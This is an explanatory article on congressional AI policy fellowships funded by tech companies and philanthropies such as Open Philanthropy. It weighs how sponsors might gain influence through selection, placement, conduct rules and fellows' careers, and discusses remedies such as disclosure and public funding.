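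The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was close to the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and was advising OpenAI on strategy. According to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, an account of Bordelon's article, Mundie proposed the programme to Sudip Parikh, the chief executive of AAAS, at a dinner in July 2023. Within weeks, AAAS decided to send six AI experts to Congress before the end of the year. They started in October, and five of them had doctorates.

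The cohort is a good example of how a sponsor's money reaches a government office:

1. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together supplied about 35% of the programme's money. The rest came from science foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including a small contribution from Mundie himself.
2. AAAS put the money into one pool, selected the fellows and paid them from the pool.
3. The fellows joined Senate offices, which directed their work and did not have to pay them. The placements were to last until the end of August 2024.

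The companies' share could pay for about two of the six fellows, but the money was pooled, so no senator had a "Google fellow" or an "OpenAI fellow". Julia MacKenzie, the chief program officer of AAAS, told Bordelon that the companies could not influence whom AAAS hired or where the fellows went. But she acknowledged that the mix of funders was unusual. Government and science foundations pay for most of AAAS's other technology programmes, and neither Google nor OpenAI had funded one before.

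Mundie said the proposal was a personal initiative that he had not discussed with any company he worked for. He had told "friends" about it, and they had decided for themselves whether to contribute. Google, IBM and OpenAI said they wanted to help Congress understand and regulate the technology.

AAAS's assurances about selection and placement, even if true, do not cover the origin of the programme. Someone with close ties to two of the five companies suggested that AAAS send AI specialists to Congress, and helped to raise the money for it. If the companies expected technically trained staff to be more sympathetic to them, they did not need to choose a fellow or an office to benefit. They may not have expected this, and the Senate offices clearly wanted the help.

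Stretton was as critical of AAAS as he had been of Horizon. He said companies should not directly or indirectly fund congressional staff who work on laws that could benefit those companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, described the cohort as part of a longer history of technology companies using their wealth to tilt policy in their favour. Officials in Congress told Bordelon that they lacked the money and people to do without such help, and that they would put workers and consumers first.

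The narrower version of the Senate's restriction on fellows would have left the cohort free to work on AI, because the technology companies, at 35%, were not the primary source of the fellows' pay. The stricter version covers the interests of every outside funder. It is hard to think of an AI bill in 2023 that was unrelated to the interests of OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, so this version would have kept the six fellows from working on AI, the subject they had come to work on.

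Bordelon also found $150,000 from Horizon among the cohort's funding. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits' tax filings, lists the payment as general support for AAAS. It also shows fellowship grants from Horizon of $543,982 to FAS and $240,000 to TechCongress. Horizon therefore funded three of the other programmes in this comparison as well as running its own. Good Ventures had supplied nearly all of Horizon's early income, so some of Moskovitz and Tuna's money probably went through two nonprofits before it reached a fellow in a Senate office, which even a careful reader of Senate disclosure forms would be unlikely to notice.

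### How the two cases differ

The two articles are easy to confuse, and Lazzaro mixed their subjects when summarising the first, before the second had appeared. Lazzaro described Open Philanthropy's fellows as "Silicon Valley forces" and then cited the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022.

The sponsors had different interests, however. Congress was considering rules that would bind the five companies that funded the AAAS cohort, and these could cost the companies money or protect them from competitors. Conflict-of-interest rules are meant for this kind of financial interest. Open Philanthropy had a view about which risks matter most, and might have welcomed a law that was expensive for every AI company, including the one in which Moskovitz had invested.

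Open Philanthropy, however, was much closer to its programme than the AAAS companies were to theirs. It paid for the whole first class, published the call for applicants and described the sort of person it wanted. The AAAS companies were minority contributors to a pool run by a society founded in 1848, which had its own long-standing way of choosing fellows. A critic of the AAAS cohort has to explain how sponsors with no role in selection could affect what the fellows did. A critic of Horizon can more easily explain how its funder could have had influence, through recruitment, but the harm is more open to dispute because people disagree in good faith about whether catastrophic risk deserves more of Congress's time.

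Oddly, the Senate's narrower rule is more likely to apply to the early Horizon fellows, whose pay came from a single source, than to the AAAS fellows, who had commercial sponsors. The rule leaves open whether a married couple's foundation counts as an "individual".

### Coverage since 2023

The criticism of Horizon in 2023 came largely from researchers who thought Congress was neglecting present harms. Two years later the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, raised a different concern, that effective altruists were shaping policy on China. Many effective altruists support export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips out of Chinese hands, and Horizon's profiles mention two fellows who worked on such controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department.

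The Examiner also looked at Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office and that of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had earlier written letters together about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer, so the article establishes only that the fellow and the bill came from the same office.

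The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones. The four senators Bordelon named in 2023 were split evenly between the parties. Neither count suggests that Horizon favours Democrats, and Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser in 2025, as a board member. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows hold varied views on export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI, or against heavy regulation of it.

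The Examiner added that Zwetsloot and another senior Horizon staff member had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy. Its founder, Jason Matheny, went on to run the RAND Corporation, which has hosted Horizon fellows. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board at one point. Horizon told the Examiner that it does not screen applicants for ideology. That may well be true, but people who have worked together and share a funder tend to hear about the same jobs, especially in a small field like AI policy.

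Technology companies have other ways of reaching the people who write AI bills. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that the ITI Institute, an industry nonprofit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung, which wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The aides included staff of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Unlike a fellowship, the trip did not pay the aides' salaries for a year, but it let the companies make their case directly to aides working on the bill.

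## Do sponsors gain influence over policy through fellows?

Sponsors probably gain some influence, mainly by deciding which subjects have fellows. There is much less evidence that they affect what individual fellows do in their offices. The programmes' rules deal mostly with fellows' conduct, so they do little to limit sponsors' influence over the choice of subjects.

A sponsor could influence policy when a programme selects its fellows, when the fellows find an office, while they work there, and when they look for their next job.

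### Who becomes a fellow

Sponsors could gain influence most directly by choosing the fellows. AAAS and Horizon both deny that donors do this in their AI programmes, but the same is not true of every AAAS fellowship. The American Geophysical Union (AGU) chooses the congressional fellow it pays for. AGU's *Review Process* describes a selection committee of former fellows and members with policy experience, which stays involved throughout the year. Hardly anyone objects to this, although geoscientists depend heavily on federal research money, and Senator Bartlett complained in 1963 about scientists in that position.

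A sponsor can also influence policy by funding fellowships on a particular subject, without choosing the fellows. AAAS does not often run fellowships on a single issue. Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who proposed its AI cohort, told Bordelon that the next regular class would not start until September 2024, too late for the debate Congress was already having. The companies' money therefore helped determine how many AI specialists the Senate had in late 2023, which did not require selecting candidates who favoured Microsoft. If Congress gains six AI specialists and no extra experts on labour law, it may come to treat AI more as a technical problem and less as a labour problem.

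TechCongress has a stricter funding rule than AAAS. Its first funder was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but Moore said in 2023 that it had taken no corporate money for two years and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. Foundations can still have ties to an industry. The Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web, a nonprofit connected with a cryptocurrency network, gave TechCongress a grant to take on nearly 50% more fellows.

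Here TechCongress's preference for generalists is probably a better safeguard than its ban on corporate money. Moore told Bordelon that he considers it a red flag when applicants want to work only on cryptocurrency or only on AI. If TechCongress acted on that view, the Filecoin grant paid for more technologists rather than more cryptocurrency specialists. The preference may be weakening a little, because TechCongress's *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* announced new "verticals", or subject areas, to help with high-priority legislation.

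Horizon refuses money from companies and from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. But it exists to bring people who know about AI and biotechnology into policy, so a donor who wants Congress to think more about those subjects can give to Horizon.

### Where they go

None of the three programmes lets a donor assign a fellow to an office. AAAS's *Applicant Agreements & Signature*, a form from the 2023 application cycle, requires fellows to be "free agents" who decide for themselves whether to accept a placement. Horizon fellows choose which hosts to approach, and TechCongress fellows look for their own offices.

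A sponsor would gain little from assigning fellows to offices, because they tend to end up in the relevant ones anyway. For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation of the programme, the policy consultant David Shorr interviewed ten TechCongress fellows and seven of their supervisors. He found that committee assignments were the deciding factor in seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow. Offices handling technology bills want technologists, and AI specialists want to work on AI bills. In 2023 the six AAAS fellows went to the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of five senators, two of whom were among Schumer's main allies on AI.

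The programmes have some influence through the advice and introductions they give. TechCongress fellows wanted more of this, and told Shorr that staff should be very direct about placements and not worry about keeping their distance from fellows' decisions. This is sensible for someone who has never worked in Congress, since some offices are badly run. But advice also steers people, and no rule about donors covers it.

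The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation linked sponsors and fellows much more openly. In 2023 it had one technology fellow "presented by" Google in Representative Barbara Lee's office and another "presented by" Facebook in Representative Bennie Thompson's. Both companies said they had no influence over the choice of fellow or office. Even so, each member knew which company had sponsored the fellow and could feel grateful to it. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Bordelon that the arrangement was probably legal and "almost certainly" unethical. AAAS avoids this problem by pooling its donors' money.

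### What they work on

AAAS has the most detailed written rules on fellows' conduct. Under the 2023 form:

- Fellows may not give special consideration to anyone who contributes to their pay, including AAAS itself.
- They must disclose potential conflicts of interest, but a disclosed conflict does not rule out a candidate.
- People who come from a company must resign before they start. Temporary leave is not enough.
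- Fellows who sit on the board of an organisation that lobbies Congress or federal agencies may have to step down for the year.

The resignation rule matters for AI because two of the six fellows in the 2023 cohort had previously worked for big technology companies. AAAS's *Expectations of STPF Staff*, the current guidance, is more general: it tells fellows to follow the ethics and conflict-of-interest policies of both AAAS and the host office, and leaves the details to their terms of agreement. It also commits AAAS to sending host agencies or other funders an annual report on fellows' activities, which is normal for a grant.

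These rules can stop a fellow from doing a sponsor a favour, but they cannot do much about a fellow who sincerely agrees with the sponsor, and probably no rule could.

Horizon and the senators' offices rely on a simpler safeguard, which is that the host directs the fellow's work. Shorr's interviews suggest that hosts do this, but that fellows also influence what their offices do. Supervisors encouraged fellows to bring their own ideas, and one senior staffer said the most successful fellows push their offices somewhat. One fellow phoned other congressional offices whose technology proposals seemed misguided to them and tried to talk those offices out of the proposals, sometimes successfully. Another attributed their own success to being "an activist more than a technologist".

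Fellows rarely draft laws, however. Seven of the ten had used letters from members to agencies or companies, six had worked on hearings and five had used meetings in the office. Only two had worked on bills and one on amendments. Their influence is therefore difficult to trace. A researcher can compare the text of a bill with what a sponsor wanted, but there is often no public record that a fellow suggested a hearing question or rebutted a lobbyist's claim. The link between a Horizon fellow and Senator Banks's chip bill, which the Washington Examiner could not confirm, is about as close as the public evidence comes to tying a fellow to a particular AI law.

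The best research on what fellows do in Congress is somewhat reassuring. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, compared science and engineering fellows with the legislative staff they worked alongside. The researchers expected fellows, who have more expertise and more time to explore an issue, to use science more often for decisions the office had not yet made. Fellows did find science easier to use, but they used it mostly to support positions their office already held, in almost exactly the same proportion as other staff.

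If a year in Congress makes scientists behave like everyone else in the office, a sponsor cannot expect them to change the office's policies much. This conclusion is tentative, because the study covered energy, environment and science issues and did not compare fellows with different sponsors. One author was AAAS's director of federal relations, and another had run an AAAS centre. AI was also an unusual subject in 2023, because many offices had not yet taken a position on it. Staff in the study had the most trouble with science when a decision was still open, so a fellow's knowledge and priorities probably matter most then.

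### What they hope to do next

Because a fellowship lasts only a year or two, fellows may consider how their work will affect their later careers. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to annoy one, and a fellow who hopes to join a think tank may be just as careful about the foundation that funds it. This kind of influence doesn't require sponsors and fellows to have any contact or to act dishonestly.

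The programmes' safeguards are weakest after the fellowship ends. AAAS requires fellows to leave their company before they start but does not stop them from going back. Horizon helps its fellows find permanent jobs in a field where its early funder also supports many of the employers.

Research on other fellowships suggests that many fellows stay in government. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, a Harvard project, followed more than 2,000 applicants to four programmes and compared fellows with finalists who did not take part. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job the year after the fellowship ended. The gap shrank but lasted at least eight years from the start of the fellowship. The finalists were more likely to go into universities, consulting, law or business.

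That is better evidence than the programmes' own retention figures because it accounts for applicants already wanting to work in government. But the four programmes studied, which include the Presidential Management Fellows and Foster America, are not among the five compared here, and AI companies probably compete harder for fellows from those five than most employers do. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied a more senior group, 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies, and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had rather than changing them.

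Pay also affects who will stay in government. In 2023, when most Horizon fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a programme shouldn't pay so much that it attracts people who would not accept a government salary afterwards. Senior places in Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship now start at $250,000, above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Horizon needed experienced people quickly, but by Zwetsloot's reasoning, people drawn by that pay are less likely to stay.

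Former fellows can also stay active in policy without a government job. According to AAAS's *About Alumni*, 76% of alumni have continued to advocate for specific policies. By then, no host office directs them, and the congressional rules for fellows do not apply to them.

### The case for fellowships

Congressional offices without a technical expert still have to decide how to vote, and many outsiders offer them advice. Max Moran (2026) writes in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That comes to roughly 350 lobbyists. The latest AAAS and TechCongress classes together have 53 fellows in Congress, only about 15 of whom work on AI.

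Travis Moore argues that fellows make Congress more independent of the industry. He told Bordelon that they can be "firmer checks on special interests" because they understand the technology. Shorr's evaluation supports this. Fellows and supervisors said that fellows were especially useful when companies and other interested parties visited the office, because the fellows could tell when their claims were wrong.

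The evaluation was sympathetic, though. The Ford Foundation, which also funds TechCongress, paid for it, as FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress* noted. Shorr wrote that the project did not focus on "probing for weakness". Still, the finding is plausible, because someone who has built software is harder to mislead about it, whoever pays them. It is less clear that a fellow from a leading AI company would question assumptions the whole industry shares.

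Kevin Kosar's main objection is that fellows leave too soon, which would apply even if sponsors had no stake in policy. Shorr found that fellows could take on real responsibility within two months, but some people he interviewed described fellows as "hitting stride" only after a year, when most terms end.

TechCongress hopes that offices will create permanent posts once they see how useful a technologist is. Some have, including the offices of Senators Wyden and Schatz, which had each kept a fellow by 2018. But demonstrating the value of technologists has not been enough to make such posts common. TechCongress has been sending fellows to Congress since 2016, and in October 2026 Irwin still could not find a House member with a personal aide who worked only on AI.

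Graves accepts much of the criticism but still defends fellowships. He considers the reliance on them "suboptimal", particularly when companies pay for fellows who work on issues that affect those companies, but he thinks fellowships are a valuable stopgap as long as Congress won't pay for permanent experts. His own think tank has hosted Horizon fellows. Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, agrees that fellowships are not a long-term solution by themselves and that the government needs its own experts. The defenders and Kosar disagree mainly about whether a stopgap makes Congress less likely to pay for permanent experts, and nobody has good evidence on that.

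### What happened to the licensing plan

Senator Blumenthal published his licensing plan in September 2023 with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. An independent body would have issued the licences. Critics of Horizon paid particular attention to the plan because a Horizon fellow worked in Blumenthal's office.

Congress has not adopted it. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026) reported in September that Congress had adjourned until after the midterm elections without passing any law to regulate AI. Dozens of AI bills were pending at the time, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June takes a different approach. According to Shaw, it would require outside safety audits of large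 developers twice a year and bar states from passing new AI regulations for three years.

The fellows may have had influence even though the plan most often linked to them failed. Most proposals in Congress fail, including many with powerful supporters. A fellow could have shaped the plan, or persuaded other senators to take catastrophic risk seriously, without being able to get a law through both chambers. There were also many other obstacles. Companies lobbied for lighter rules, and about one in five members of Congress had household investments in AI companies or their suppliers.

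Even if the plan had passed, that would not have proved that sponsors gained influence through fellows either. Blumenthal and Hawley might have proposed licensing without any fellows, especially since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had publicly recommended it to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023. The sponsors may not have wanted the same result, and Horizon says it takes no position on policy.

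Timing can also mislead. The congressional aides who went on the industry-funded trip to Austin returned four days before the June draft appeared. The draft is 269 pages long, so its drafters must have written most of it before the trip. A fellow who joins an office shortly before it introduces a bill could likewise look influential only because of the timing.

A proper test would compare similar offices with and without fellows, before and after the fellows arrived, and look at what the offices worked on as well as what they passed. It would also compare fellows with different sponsors, which would require researchers to know who the sponsors are.

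### Possible remedies

Disclosure is the easiest place to start. The House could require reports on who pays each fellow, as the Senate does, a change the Project On Government Oversight proposed in 2016. But those reports could still leave the original donors hidden, and tax filings do not supply the missing names. Grantable lists Horizon's largest grant of 2024, $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, with the stated purpose "health". A stronger rule would require programmes to name every large donor to the host office and the public, including the person behind a donor-advised fund. Some programmes would lose a lot of money, because they would have to turn down large gifts from people who wanted to stay anonymous. Disclosure would not remove a sponsor's influence, but it would let a senator take that influence into account.

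Keeping fellows away from their sponsor's interests works well when those interests are narrow, but it would leave an AI fellow funded by AI companies with almost nothing to do. It would be simpler for AI fellowships to refuse all corporate money, as TechCongress and Horizon do. This would not deal with foundations, whose interests can be as broad as "the long-term effects of AI", but it would remove the sponsors with the most obvious financial stake.

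Pooling donations makes it harder for a donor to claim a particular fellow, but it would be a better safeguard if donors also could not choose the fellows' subject. In 2023, AAAS pooled the companies' contributions in a fund that could pay only for AI fellows. If the companies had given to its general congressional programme instead, AAAS could have decided how many AI specialists Congress needed. Fewer companies might have contributed, which would have suggested that some wanted to fund AI fellows specifically.

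Paying fellows with public money would remove private sponsors entirely, and it would cost little. At the $91,000 that the American Institute of Physics pays, stipends for all 38 of AAAS's congressional fellows would come to about $3.5 million a year. The government already pays the Presidential Innovation Fellows, but members of Congress are reluctant to spend money on their own staff.

Permanent technical staff would answer more of the objections than any other remedy, including Kosar's. The latest bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment would only partly provide this. It would require the new office to answer members' questions within two weeks, which would address the old complaint about slow reports. But Will reported that the bill specifies no funding, and that the staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up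 to a year. Such an office could share the fellowships' problems of high turnover and experts who expect to return to their employers. It could be worse in one respect, because AAAS requires people from industry to resign first. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

Representative Nathaniel Moran is recruiting an AI fellow for his personal staff in the next Congress, which begins in January, rather than waiting for a new office. Irwin expects other members to do the same. The fellow will join an aide who already covers AI among other subjects. No outside programme will choose the candidates or match them with an office, so Moran avoids most of the ways a sponsor could gain influence. The field is still small, and many qualified people have worked for AI companies or for nonprofits that depend on a few large donors. Kosar would also point out that a fellow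 who leaves when that Congress ends will take the expertise along.

Moran also had firm views on AI before he advertised the job. In June he introduced a bill that would make leading AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and in July he co-sponsored another that would require them to be able to shut down their models. If he introduces similar bills next year, his new fellow may well have drafted them, but the fellow will not be the source of his interest in AI.
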